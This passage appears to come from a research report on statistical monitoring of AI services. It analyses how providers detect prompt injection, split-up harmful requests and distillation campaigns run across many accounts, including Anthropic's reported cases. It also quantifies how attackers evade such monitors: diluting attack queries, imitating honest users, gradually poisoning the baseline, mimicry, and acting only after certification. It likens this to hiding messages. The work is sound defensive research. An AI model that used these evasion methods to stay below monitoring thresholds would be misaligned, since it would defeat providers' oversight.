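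A scorer that works well on one type of attack can fail on another. The benchmark also includes prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged the intent behind the requests was the best at separating split-up requests from normal use, but it was right only 52% of the time on prompt injection. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action was right 98.5% of the time.

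These monitors, like a Shewhart chart, don't accumulate evidence, so the benchmark can't show whether a CUSUM on the same scores would do better.

Accumulating evidence may be more useful across an account's conversations than within one. Suppose a monitor flags 88.7% of attack conversations and 7.9% of benign ones, as SafeDream does on XGuard-Train. Each flagged conversation then adds $\ln(0.887/0.079)=2.42$ to the account's total, and each unflagged one subtracts 2.10. With the usual threshold of 13.8, an account that keeps attacking sets off the alarm after seven or eight conversations. The example service would get at most about one false alarm a week, instead of the 79,000 from raising an alarm at every flagged conversation.

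This assumes that an honest user's flags are independent, which they won't be if the user asks about the same sensitive subject every day. An honest user's total still tends to fall as long as the monitor flags fewer than about 46% of their conversations, which leaves some room for error. The method also works only if the attacker needs more than seven conversations and holds them all on one account.

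## Can monitoring find a campaign spread over many accounts?

An attacker with thousands of accounts can keep the evidence on each one below any detection threshold. Anthropic alleges that several companies have copied Claude this way. Outsiders can't inspect the company's records, but its account includes unusually detailed figures for campaigns of this kind.

### The campaigns Anthropic describes

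In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. An ordinary volume limit could catch accounts that busy.

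Moonshot's accounts each sent far fewer requests. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, less than half the average on the example service.

Anthropic names several clues that exposed the February campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, and request metadata led to particular researchers. Other clues included repetitive prompts, IP addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

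The September report is less specific. Anthropic looks for metadata that ties accounts to proxy services, which resell access to Claude, and runs classifiers trained to recognise extraction. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Khilar writes that this prompt linked Alibaba's accounts, but Anthropic does not say that it exposed them.

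*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June. The September total is five times as large and covers an overlapping period, so Anthropic may have attributed more traffic to Alibaba between the two counts.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common practice and that Anthropic's accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime as well. Three US security agencies have made similar accusations against Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop.

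Most of the clues Anthropic names come from the accounts and their connections, and attackers can hide many of these clues. Alibaba's accounts allegedly included nearly 5,000 that used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Researchers have therefore studied how much a provider can learn from the queries alone.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

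The kernel test in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* does not use account information. It takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries and measures its maximum mean discrepancy from each of 20 benign samples of the same size. It raises an alarm if the average of the 20 results is higher than 95% of the values from comparing benign samples with one another.

The researchers tested the method on 14 combinations of attack and benign traffic. It flagged every window that contained only attack queries, 94% of windows with 10% attack queries, and 59% of windows with 5%. It also flagged 0.3% of benign windows, although a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5%. The rate was probably lower because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

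Another method, which measures each query's distance from the centre of benign traffic, caught 71% of windows at the 5% level. But it also flagged 14% of benign windows, so it would take far more work to run.

The test needs large windows. In an experiment on five of the combinations, where 5% of queries were attacks, it caught 74% of 1,500-query windows but only 1% of 100-query windows. The smaller windows contained only about five attack queries each. One of Moonshot's relay accounts would take about nine months to fill a 1,500-query window by itself, so the provider has to pool accounts. But if the example service pooled all its traffic, Moonshot's relay would supply only about three of every 1,500 queries.

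The benign sample also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 1% of it, detection at the 5% level fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 10%, the test flagged 94% of the benign windows because they no longer matched the contaminated sample. It flagged none of the windows in which 10% of queries were attacks, since those did match.

The false-alarm rate was low because conditions were favourable. The researchers drew their benign windows at random from fixed collections, such as film reviews and reading questions, so traffic didn't drift and users didn't act together. On Khilar's weeks of real chat, the same kind of test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time and caught 60% of campaigns that sent mathematics questions.

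### How Khilar's monitor finds a group

Khilar tracks which account sent each query and looks for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same way. For each test, Khilar inserted a campaign of 50 colluding accounts into a window of real traffic from the WildChat log. Together the accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent as many as a typical honest account.

The monitor begins by summarising each account. It turns every query $x_k$ into an embedding $\varphi(x_k)$ and applies a few hundred random probes $\omega_j$. For account $a$, which sent $n_a$ queries, it computes

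$$\rho_a(\omega_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{n_a}e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j\cdot\varphi(x_k)}$$

Each term is an arrow of length 1, and its angle depends on where the query lies in the space of meanings. The arrows of similar queries point in almost the same direction, so they add up to a long arrow, while those of unrelated queries mostly cancel.

Some topics are always popular, so the monitor then subtracts what normal traffic would produce:

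$$y_a=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\frac{\rho_a-n_a\mu}{\sqrt{n_a}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average contribution of one benign query over the previous four weeks, and $\Sigma$ describes how such queries usually vary. Dividing by $\sqrt{n_a}$ makes busy and quiet accounts comparable. The result, $y_a$, is the account's deviation from normal traffic. Its length measures how unusual the account is, and its direction shows how the account differs, for example that more of its queries are about mathematics.

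Next, the monitor compares every pair of accounts:

$$C_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{r}$$

where $r$ is the number of entries in each deviation. $C_{ab}$ is large when both deviations are long and point the same way. From these comparisons, the monitor calculates the leading eigenvector, a set of weights that is largest for the accounts behind the strongest common pattern. The smallest set of accounts that carries half of the weight becomes the suspected group.

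Finally, the monitor scores the group by the ratio of coarse to fine clustering and raises an alarm if the score is unusually high compared with past weeks. The whole calculation for a few hundred accounts takes about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Why direction resists dilution

An attacker can weaken this monitor by dilution, which shortens each account's deviation. Suppose 50 colluding accounts share a deviation of length 2. If we ignore random variation and the constant $r$, they contribute $50\times2^2=200$ to the strongest pattern. A student who asks only about chemistry and has a deviation of length 12 contributes $12^2=144$ alone, so the campaign's contribution is still larger.

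If the colluders then make half of their queries ordinary, their shared deviation shrinks to length 1, their contribution falls to 50, and the monitor selects the student instead.

Khilar's remedy is to compare only directions. The monitor subtracts the week's average deviation from every account, which gives $\tilde y_a$, and replaces $C$ with

$$R_{ab}=\frac{\tilde y_a\cdot\tilde y_b}{\lVert\tilde y_a\rVert\,\lVert\tilde y_b\rVert}\quad(a\neq b),\qquad R_{aa}=0$$

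Because $R_{aa}$ is zero, the student's similarity to themselves doesn't count, and nobody else deviates in quite the same direction. The 50 colluders' deviations still point the same way, however short they are. In the simplified example, the colluders contribute 49 both before and after dilution.

Diluting a campaign with ordinary queries makes it somewhat harder to detect, because those queries add random variation that makes the colluding accounts' directions less alike. But the presence of one unusual customer can no longer hide an attacker.

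### What the monitor caught

Khilar designed the monitor by testing it repeatedly on the same 24 weeks, which tends to make results look too good. To correct for this, Khilar fixed every setting and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 74 of the 184 failed.

The next table gives the results for those 17 weeks, in windows of 64 to 252 accounts. An alarm counted as a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm on the same window without the campaign. The version in the last column scores up to 20 groups found by direction and keeps the highest score.

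| Traffic | Length and direction | Direction only | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions from a public dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same questions, half diluted | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Comparing directions is the only approach here that withstood dilution. It caught 50% to 57% of diluted campaigns when Khilar repeated the test with different prompts, 89% with another embedding model, and 96% in windows that included all of a week's accounts with at least five queries. Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of campaigns in the earlier weeks.

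Scoring 20 groups backfired because the threshold then has to allow for the most suspicious of 20 honest groups.

The hardest campaign to detect used only prompts that real users had written, half of them chosen because they were about mathematics. The direction-based monitor caught it about as often as it raised false alarms. Yet the monitor scored a window with this campaign higher than an attack-free window 97% of the time.

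With separation this good, a 1% threshold would catch about 63% of these campaigns if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. The monitor caught only 4%, probably because a few attack-free windows scored far above the rest and pushed the threshold up. Adding up moderately high scores over several weeks might work better, but Khilar didn't try that with this score.

Part of the separation also comes from how the test was built. Khilar assembled the colluding accounts from many people's prompts, so each account stays on a topic less than any real person would. Even accounts filled with random real prompts scored higher than attack-free windows 88% of the time.

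### Honest users coordinate too

Shared deadlines and scripts mean that a monitor looking for the most coordinated group will find one every week, even without an attack. Khilar's central finding is that a campaign must stand out more than any of these honest groups. The score it has to beat is $B_\alpha$, defined by

$$P_0\!\left(\max_{G\ \text{benign}}\psi(G)\le B_\alpha\right)=1-\alpha$$

where $\psi(G)$ is the score of group $G$ and $P_0$ is the probability in a week without a campaign. With $\alpha=1\%$, no honest group scores above $B_\alpha$ in 99% of weeks. Khilar concedes that this is little more than a definition of the threshold. Its value is that a provider can measure $B_\alpha$ from its own traffic without having seen an attack.

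Detection can fail abruptly when honest users coordinate, as a simulated attack on an image classifier shows. With 20 of 100 accounts colluding, Khilar's tests caught every campaign when honest users were nearly independent, but none once each window contained about one tight group of ten honest accounts that sent half their queries on a single narrow subject. The honest groups scored 83 to 159 for concentration, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns, on a scale where independent queries score 1.

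Coordination among honest accounts also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest common pattern in real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling queries among accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the period used for design, and 2.22 times as strong in the later period. The monitor that scores 20 groups caught around 40% of diluted campaigns in the earlier period and none in the later one.

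The clearest problem is false alarms on honest evaluation teams. When ten honest accounts ran a public set of school mathematics problems, the direction-based monitor raised an alarm every time. With three accounts, it did so 34% of the time. The version that also uses length raised an alarm almost 90% of the time with either three or ten accounts.

Khilar expected the score to flag computer-generated training questions, but it flagged questions written by people even more often. The score detects a group with an unusual shared topic. Broad evaluations were much less of a problem. A test of general knowledge set off the length-based version only 2% to 7% of the time.

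An investigator therefore needs evidence other than the queries to tell an evaluation team from a competitor. A provider could ask customers to register large evaluations in advance, but it would have to verify the customers' identities, as it would when using separate baselines for security researchers.

### Queries that look like everyone else's

Topic matters just as much in other tests. In Khilar's earlier weeks, the length-based monitor caught 93% of campaigns made of mathematics questions, 62% of those made of programming tasks, and only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a broad collection of generated instructions.

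Liu, Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026). Their benchmark compares six extraction attacks and ten defences, three of which examine queries. They tested those three on an attack that generates questions from templates and follow-ups, and on one that takes prompts from existing collections. Real chat messages made up 80% of the prompts in those collections.

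| Detector | Generated questions caught | Existing prompts caught | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT, which looks for similar pairs of queries | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

The test was small. Each batch held 50 queries, compared with 1,500 in the kernel test's original windows, and only four benign batches were available for measuring false alarms. PRADA's 25% false-alarm rate means it flagged one of the four, and a detector that flagged none could still have a true false-alarm rate of around 50%. The difference between the attacks is more reliable because it is based on 20 batches of each.

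Copies trained on existing prompts weren't consistently worse than copies trained on generated questions. In one pair of models, the copy trained on existing prompts averaged 61% on six ability tests, and the other averaged 59%. In another pair, the averages were 58% and 63%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also tested defences that don't depend on spotting the queries. Some put hidden signals in the answers so that a provider can recognise a model trained on them, but the signals often failed to carry over to the copy. Another method compares a suspect model's answers with the original's, but it tended to rate unrelated models as more likely to be copies than the actual copies. A provider that misses a campaign therefore can't count on proving the theft afterwards.

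Relays such as the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot may be even harder to detect, because their prompts come from real users. Khilar argues that if relayed traffic has exactly the same distribution as ordinary traffic, no monitor limited to queries can tell them apart. It is unknown whether the distributions do match. A relay may mix several people's conversations in one account or forward only the most valuable requests, and Khilar didn't simulate either case.

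### When colluders are rare

The detection rates in Khilar's main tests apply to windows where colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. Real shares are probably far lower. All 24,000 accounts from Anthropic's February report would be 2.4% of the example service's one million accounts, and Moonshot's 5,380 would be about 0.5%.

When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

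The campaign's signal is still detectable at that scale. Khilar built populations of up to 10,000 accounts by combining accounts from different weeks, and kept the campaign at 50 accounts. When Khilar gave the monitor a list of the colluding accounts, their score stayed above the threshold at every population size. Without the list, the monitor failed because it selected the wrong group. With 10,000 accounts, three other patterns were stronger than the plain campaign's, and eight were stronger than the diluted campaign's.

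Scoring up to 20 groups can, in principle, find a campaign spread over many accounts. When Khilar set the threshold using the test data itself, which a provider can't do, this method found the plain campaign in 93% to 100% of windows, even with 10,000 accounts. With thresholds set in advance, the false-alarm rate was 5% at best, and the monitor caught no more than 10% of diluted campaigns. The test populations also combined different weeks, which probably made detection too easy because it broke up honest groups that act together in the same week.

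Splitting the service into small windows doesn't help. The example service would need 4,000 windows of 250 accounts, and a 1.9% false-alarm rate would produce about 76 false alarms a week. A campaign of 50 accounts would also have about one account in each window it reached, so no window would contain a group to find. In Khilar's tests with one colluder per window, every detector failed all 352 times.

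The data also make it uncertain how the monitor would perform in practice. WildChat doesn't identify accounts, so Khilar treated each hashed IP address as one. People who share an office address are counted as one account, and someone who uses a VPN, which changes the visible address, may be counted as several. Only a provider could repeat the test with real accounts. WildChat also covers consumer chat, while extraction campaigns often use the developer API.

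### Starting from accounts already under suspicion

Queries are more useful when a provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. When Khilar's length-based monitor raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders. But the flagged group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so banning it would leave most of them running.

Khilar also tested whether the monitor could find the rest of a campaign once some of its accounts were known. The monitor started with 30% of the colluders, which a provider might identify from shared payment cards, and added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar in direction to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Real results would be worse, because the test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and it set thresholds from the test data. This is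 still Khilar's most encouraging result at realistic shares of colluders, because the monitor no longer has to find the right group by itself.

A provider can also learn from how other accounts react when it acts against a group. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. In Khilar's test for this kind of reaction, the provider slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether similar accounts become busier in those weeks or just afterwards. Because the weeks are random, drift in ordinary traffic can't push the false alarm rate above the intended level.

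In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the suspected group. It also raised an alarm for 82% to 98% of honest teams that shared a queue of work and switched accounts when one slowed down. The test takes 12 weeks, and Khilar estimates that each detection would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts.

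## How far can an attacker delay or avoid detection?

The delay formula $h/D$ applies to a fixed attack distribution, but an attacker who suspects monitoring can choose queries that make $D$ smaller. They can also try to change the record of benign traffic that the monitor uses for comparison. Both approaches work to some extent, but they slow the attacker down or leave them with fewer useful queries.

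### What dilution costs

Suppose the attacker sends nine ordinary queries for every attack query. In the running example, this lowers the account's flag rate to $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times10\%=1.9\%$, and the relative entropy falls from 0.144 to 0.0032 per query. With a threshold of 13.8, even a CUSUM designed for this mixture takes about 4,270 queries to raise the alarm, compared with 96 for the undiluted campaign. About 427 of those 4,270 queries are attacks. The attacker gets about four times as many attack queries through before the alarm, but has to send 44 times as many queries in total, which takes 43 weeks at 100 queries a week.

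The general rule comes from writing the diluted traffic as $f_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)f_0+\varepsilon f_1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of attack queries. Let $r=f_1/f_0-1$, which averages zero in benign traffic. Then

$$D(f_\varepsilon\|f_0)=\mathbb{E}_0\bigl[(1+\varepsilon r)\ln(1+\varepsilon r)\bigr]\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_0[r^2]$$

The term in $\varepsilon$ disappears because $r$ averages zero, so the term in $\varepsilon^2$ is the largest one left. Dilution hurts the defender by making extra flags rarer and by making each flag weaker evidence, because a flag is now only 1.9 times as probable under attack as in normal use, instead of ten times.

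For the example classifier, $\mathbb{E}_0[r^2]$ is 0.82, so with a threshold of 13.8 the delay is about $34/\varepsilon^2$ queries, of which about $34/\varepsilon$ are attack queries. When the attack share is small, halving it quadruples the delay and doubles the number of attack queries sent before the alarm. The next table uses the exact relative entropy, which the approximation overstates at larger shares.

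| Attack share | Account's flag rate | Queries before the alarm | Attack queries among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 96 | 96 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 277 | 139 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4,270 | 427 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 15,400 | 770 |
| 1% | 1.09% | 348,000 | 3,480 |

### A CUSUM that expects a stronger attack

These delays assume that the defender knows the attack share. A CUSUM tuned to the undiluted attack does much worse, because its total falls on average whenever the flag rate is below about 4%. An attacker can keep the flag rate below that level by keeping attacks under about a third of the stream.

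If one query in ten is an attack, this CUSUM's total falls by 0.05 per query on average, so only an unlucky run of flags can set off the alarm. That takes roughly 150,000 queries, of which 15,000 are attacks. An attacker who can see their own flags doesn't have to rely on luck, because they can hold back whenever the total gets high.

A mixture rule recovers most of the loss. If it combines four CUSUMs designed for flag rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the 2% CUSUM still rises on diluted traffic with a 1.9% flag rate. It reaches its threshold of 15.2 after about 4,700 queries, 470 of them attacks, only about a tenth slower than a CUSUM designed for the actual share of attacks.

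But the 2% CUSUM also drifts downwards once attacks make up less than about 5% of the stream. The defender could add candidates closer to 1%, but a CUSUM that can detect a flag rate of 1.2% will also raise the alarm for honest users with that rate.

### Is there a best amount of dilution?

In the table, the threshold is fixed at 13.8, and an attacker who dilutes enough can get any number of queries through. But a defender looking for a weak attack can use a lower threshold, because the guarantee that the average run to false alarm is at least $e^h$ becomes very conservative when each query adds little evidence. The total then takes much longer to reach any given height by chance.

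Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work out what happens when the attacker knows the required average run $\gamma$ and picks an attack distribution to suit it. As the attack gets closer to benign traffic, two classical approximations for CUSUM become exact:

$$\text{average run}\approx\frac{e^h-h-1}{D(f_0\|f_\varepsilon)},\qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D(f_\varepsilon\|f_0)}$$

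At an attack share of 10%, the first formula gives an average run of one million with a threshold of only 7.9. The delay is then about 2,100 queries instead of 4,270. The next table applies the same formulas to other shares, each with an average run of one million and a CUSUM designed for that share.

| Attack share | Queries before the alarm | Attack queries among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 |
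| 10% | 2,100 | 210 |
| 1% | 70,000 | 700 |
| 0.4% | 212,000 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 590,000 | 590 |

The attacker gets the most attack queries through before the alarm, about 850 on average, when about one query in 250 is an attack. If the attacker dilutes the attacks further, the alarm comes nearly as late as a false alarm would, so the attacker gains little extra time but sends fewer attacks per query.

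Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of $\log\gamma$, which happens when $\gamma D$ stays bounded as $\gamma$ grows. Their earlier paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), studies a continuous signal whose average shifts by $\mu$ when the attack starts, and defines damage as $\mu$ times the delay. The maximum damage grows in proportion to $\sqrt\gamma$, and the attacker achieves it with a shift of about $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

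By the same rule, increasing the average run between false alarms in the example from one million to 100 million queries raises the maximum from about 850 attack queries to about 8,500. The same change delays detection of an undiluted campaign by only about 32 queries. Making false alarms rarer therefore helps a patient attacker, who dilutes the campaign, much more than a careless one.

Time limits the attacker, though. Sending 212,000 queries from one account at 100 a week would take about 40 years. At 850 a day, the average per account that Anthropic's figures imply for Alibaba's campaign at its peak, it would take about eight months. The maximum assumes that the defender designed the CUSUM for the share that the attacker chose. A defender who doesn't know the share has to use a mixture and accept some extra delay.

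### Traffic that matches honest users

Dilution leaves some difference between attack and benign traffic. Khilar applies standard arguments to groups of accounts to prove four results about what happens as that difference shrinks.

The first result concerns a campaign that behaves exactly like some honest group. Suppose that such a group $G$ appears in a week with probability $\pi$, and that its queries have the same joint distribution as the campaign's and are independent of the rest of the week's traffic. A week with the campaign then looks just like a benign week in which $G$ happened to appear. For any test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$,

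$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign})=P_0(\text{alarm}\mid G)\le\frac{P_0(\text{alarm})}{\pi}\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If honest groups of this kind appear in one week out of five, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 5% of the campaigns that look like them. Catching more would mean flagging the honest groups too often to keep that rate. If the honest group appears only once in 100 weeks, the limit rises to 100% and no longer protects the attacker. To tell campaigns from honest groups of the same kind, the provider needs a feature the two don't share, such as a payment method.

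Attackers without access to real users' queries have difficulty matching them. Khilar had a language model rewrite school mathematics problems in the style of real chat messages, and a classifier accepted only 7.9% of the rewritten problems as user-like. A company can avoid this difficulty by relaying its own customers' requests.

The next result is that a campaign has to stand out more when there are more honest groups, if their scores are independent. If the number of honest groups in a week follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\nu$, the chance that none scores above the threshold $\tau$ is $e^{-\nu\bar F(\tau)}$, where $\bar F(\tau)$ is the chance that a given group does. Setting this to $1-\alpha$ gives $\bar F(\tau)\approx\alpha/\nu$. With 100 honest groups and $\alpha=1\%$, the campaign has to score higher than all but about one in 10,000 honest groups. Khilar's own data do not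 support the independence assumption, because the threshold for the main score stayed roughly flat as the population grew from 250 to 10,000 accounts.

Khilar's third result uses Wald's formula to estimate that detection takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks, so any fixed positive difference eventually leads to detection. If benign traffic can follow several distributions, $D$ is the relative entropy to the closest one. For example, if the provider has to tolerate honest accounts with flag rates anywhere from 1% to 2%, an undiluted attack still takes only about 164 queries to detect. But a campaign in which up to 11% of queries are attacks keeps the account's flag rate within the honest range, so the difference is zero and waiting longer doesn't help.

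### The hardest campaign to detect

The fourth result identifies the best mixture for an attacker who needs a certain kind of query. Let $S$ be the set of useful queries, such as mathematics questions, and $p$ its share of benign traffic. The attacker wants a larger share $c$. The distribution closest to benign traffic is then

$$Q^*=c\,P_0(\cdot\mid S)+(1-c)\,P_0(\cdot\mid S^c)$$

where $S^c$ is everything outside $S$. This is real traffic with the useful queries weighted more heavily. To see why it is best, split the relative entropy into two parts. One part measures how often the attacker asks useful questions, and the other measures how the attacker's queries differ from honest ones within $S$ and outside it. The attacker can reduce the second part to zero by asking exactly what honest users ask, in the same proportions within each set. The first part remains:

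$$d(c\|p)=c\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}$$

In the WildChat log, mathematics made up 1.48% of benign queries. If half of a campaign's queries are about mathematics, $d(c\|p)$ is 1.42 per query. If honest queries were independent draws from all benign traffic, an ideal test that knew which accounts to watch would need about three queries to detect the campaign at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Khilar's monitor caught only 4% of these campaigns. It had no information about which accounts to watch, and real users' questions aren't independent random samples of everyone's traffic. A student, for example, may ask only about mathematics.

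When $c$ is close to $p$, the remaining relative entropy is about $(c-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$, by the same kind of approximation as for dilution. To stay hidden from the ideal test for $n$ queries, the attacker has to keep the total evidence below $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This limits the number of useful queries beyond the honest share to

$$m\approx\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

Over 12 weeks at 1,640 queries a week, this comes to about 51 extra mathematics questions on top of the 291 expected in the same number of benign queries. Sending four times as many queries only doubles the number of extra questions. The inverse-square rule for dilution gives the same result, because an attacker must halve the attack share to stay hidden four times as long.

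Splitting the campaign across accounts weakens this limit if the provider monitors each account separately. With 100 accounts, each sends a hundredth of the queries and can hide a tenth as many extra useful ones as one account running the whole campaign could, so together they can hide ten times as many.

An attacker can instead make each account imitate a user who naturally asks many useful questions. The queries from such an account look entirely normal for that type of user, so the only evidence is that there are more of these users than usual. Khilar estimates how many an attacker can add over $w$ weeks:

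$$K^*\approx\sqrt{\frac{2Aq\ln(1/\alpha)}{w(1-q)}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of accounts on the service and $q$ is the share that belong to honest users of that type. In WildChat $q$ is 0.25%, which allows about 14 such accounts over 12 weeks on a service with 100,000 accounts, and about 44 on the example service, which has one million. The limit is low because these users are rare. It also assumes that their normal number is known and stable, but a new school term could change that number by far more than 44.

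### The connection to hidden messages

People who hide messages face the same limit. In steganography, a sender hides a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. In covert communication, a sender hides the fact that a radio is transmitting by keeping the signal close to the background noise. Honest queries correspond to the photograph or the noise, and the monitor corresponds to the person looking for the hidden message or signal.

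The main result in covert communication is the square-root law, under which a sender can transmit on the order of $\sqrt n$ bits in $n$ uses of a channel while the observer does little better than guessing (*Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*, 2020). The same law appears in steganography (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, 2024).

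They also point out that the law may not hold if the observer is unsure how the noise is distributed. An AI provider is usually in this position, because benign traffic drifts and honest users differ. In the example with honest flag rates between 1% and 2%, the attacker can keep attacks at 11% of the stream indefinitely. The number of hidden attack queries then grows in proportion to $n$, much faster than $\sqrt n$. The square-root law therefore limits attackers only if the defender knows the distribution of benign traffic very precisely.

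### Teaching the monitor that an attack is normal

A monitor that updates its baseline for benign traffic from recent records relies on those records containing no attacks. An attacker can get attack traffic into them before the main campaign begins.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues measured how much an attacker could weaken a detector of network floods by adding traffic during its training. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. With clean training data, it missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% during the training week, the miss rate doubled. A 10% increase raised it to 24%.

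A slower attack did more damage. Increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, a "boiling frog" strategy, gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* shows that an attacker who takes somewhat longer can add much less traffic. *Antidote* (2009) evaluates three such schemes and presents a defence that learns the normal patterns with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

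Khilar found the same weakness in monitoring for model extraction. The test compared campaigns that started suddenly with ones that grew gradually during the weeks used to calibrate the monitor. The table shows how often each detector caught the campaign at full volume in the 17 later weeks.

| How the monitor finds a group | Sudden campaign | Gradual campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Length and direction | 80% | 2% |
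| Direction only | 98% | 32% |
| Direction only, up to 20 groups | 89% | 0% |

The gradual campaign did so much damage because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores. Once more than 1% of the past windows contain the campaign, their high scores determine the threshold. The campaign also enters the reference traffic, so its topics start to look normal.

Contamination would weaken a CUSUM on classifier flags less, because its baseline is an average. If contamination raised the assumed benign flag rate from 1% to 1.9%, an undiluted attack would take about 156 queries to detect instead of 96. But the one-in-ten campaign that caused the contamination would become undetectable, because its flag rate would equal the baseline.

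The obvious defence is a frozen reference, a copy of old traffic that new queries can't change. In Khilar's earlier test weeks, a gradual campaign cut the length-based monitor's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and a frozen reference brought it back to 44%. The false-alarm rate with the frozen reference was 5.2%, because the copy gets out of date as ordinary traffic drifts. The copy also protects the provider only if no campaign was running when it was made.

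Khilar caught only 3% of gradual campaigns by comparing the two references directly, even though a gradual campaign should make the recent reference move away from the frozen one. The paper recommends keeping frozen copies beside the updated ones and checking whether the alarm thresholds are rising. This gives an analyst something to investigate, but no one has shown that it reliably distinguishes a slow campaign from drift.

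### Opponents who know the detector

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion that copies behaviour the detector has learned to accept. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and has a good idea of what it classifies as normal, because software that many sites use is hard to keep secret. An AI provider can hide more, since its detector and traffic records stay on its own computers. But an attacker can still learn something about the detector by seeing which accounts the provider bans.

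Game theory can help design a detector for an opponent who will respond to it. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) studies a network in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. The defender commits to a detection rule, and the attacker then chooses what those sensors report, knowing the rule, all the observations and the time of the change. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) treats the simpler problem of deciding between two hypotheses and finds an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

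These results don't transfer directly to AI models, because a provider normally trusts its own classifiers but not the queries they score. The order of moves is still realistic, because a provider has to run some detection rule and attackers can adapt to it. The relevant detection delay is therefore the delay under the attacker's best response.

An attacker can also wait until nobody is watching. Singh analyses safety assessments that end with a certificate which later behaviour can't revoke. The attacker does nothing until the certificate is issued and then starts to interfere. Before certification, the system behaves exactly like one that isn't under attack, so no statistical test can tell the difference. If an honest system passes with probability at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now the chance of failing the assessment, the expected number of extra violations over the next $H$ unwatched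 tasks is at least

$$H\,(v-p_{\text{clean}})(1-\gamma)$$

Here $v$ is the violation rate under attack and $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the rate without an attack. A stricter test or a later certificate doesn't remove this term as long as honest systems still pass equally often.

Wald's test has this weakness if a provider uses it to clear accounts permanently. Suppose 99% of honest accounts pass, and an attacker sends 1,000 attack queries after passing. On average, the classifier would flag about 89 more queries than it would among 1,000 from an honest account, but the monitor would no longer count the flags.

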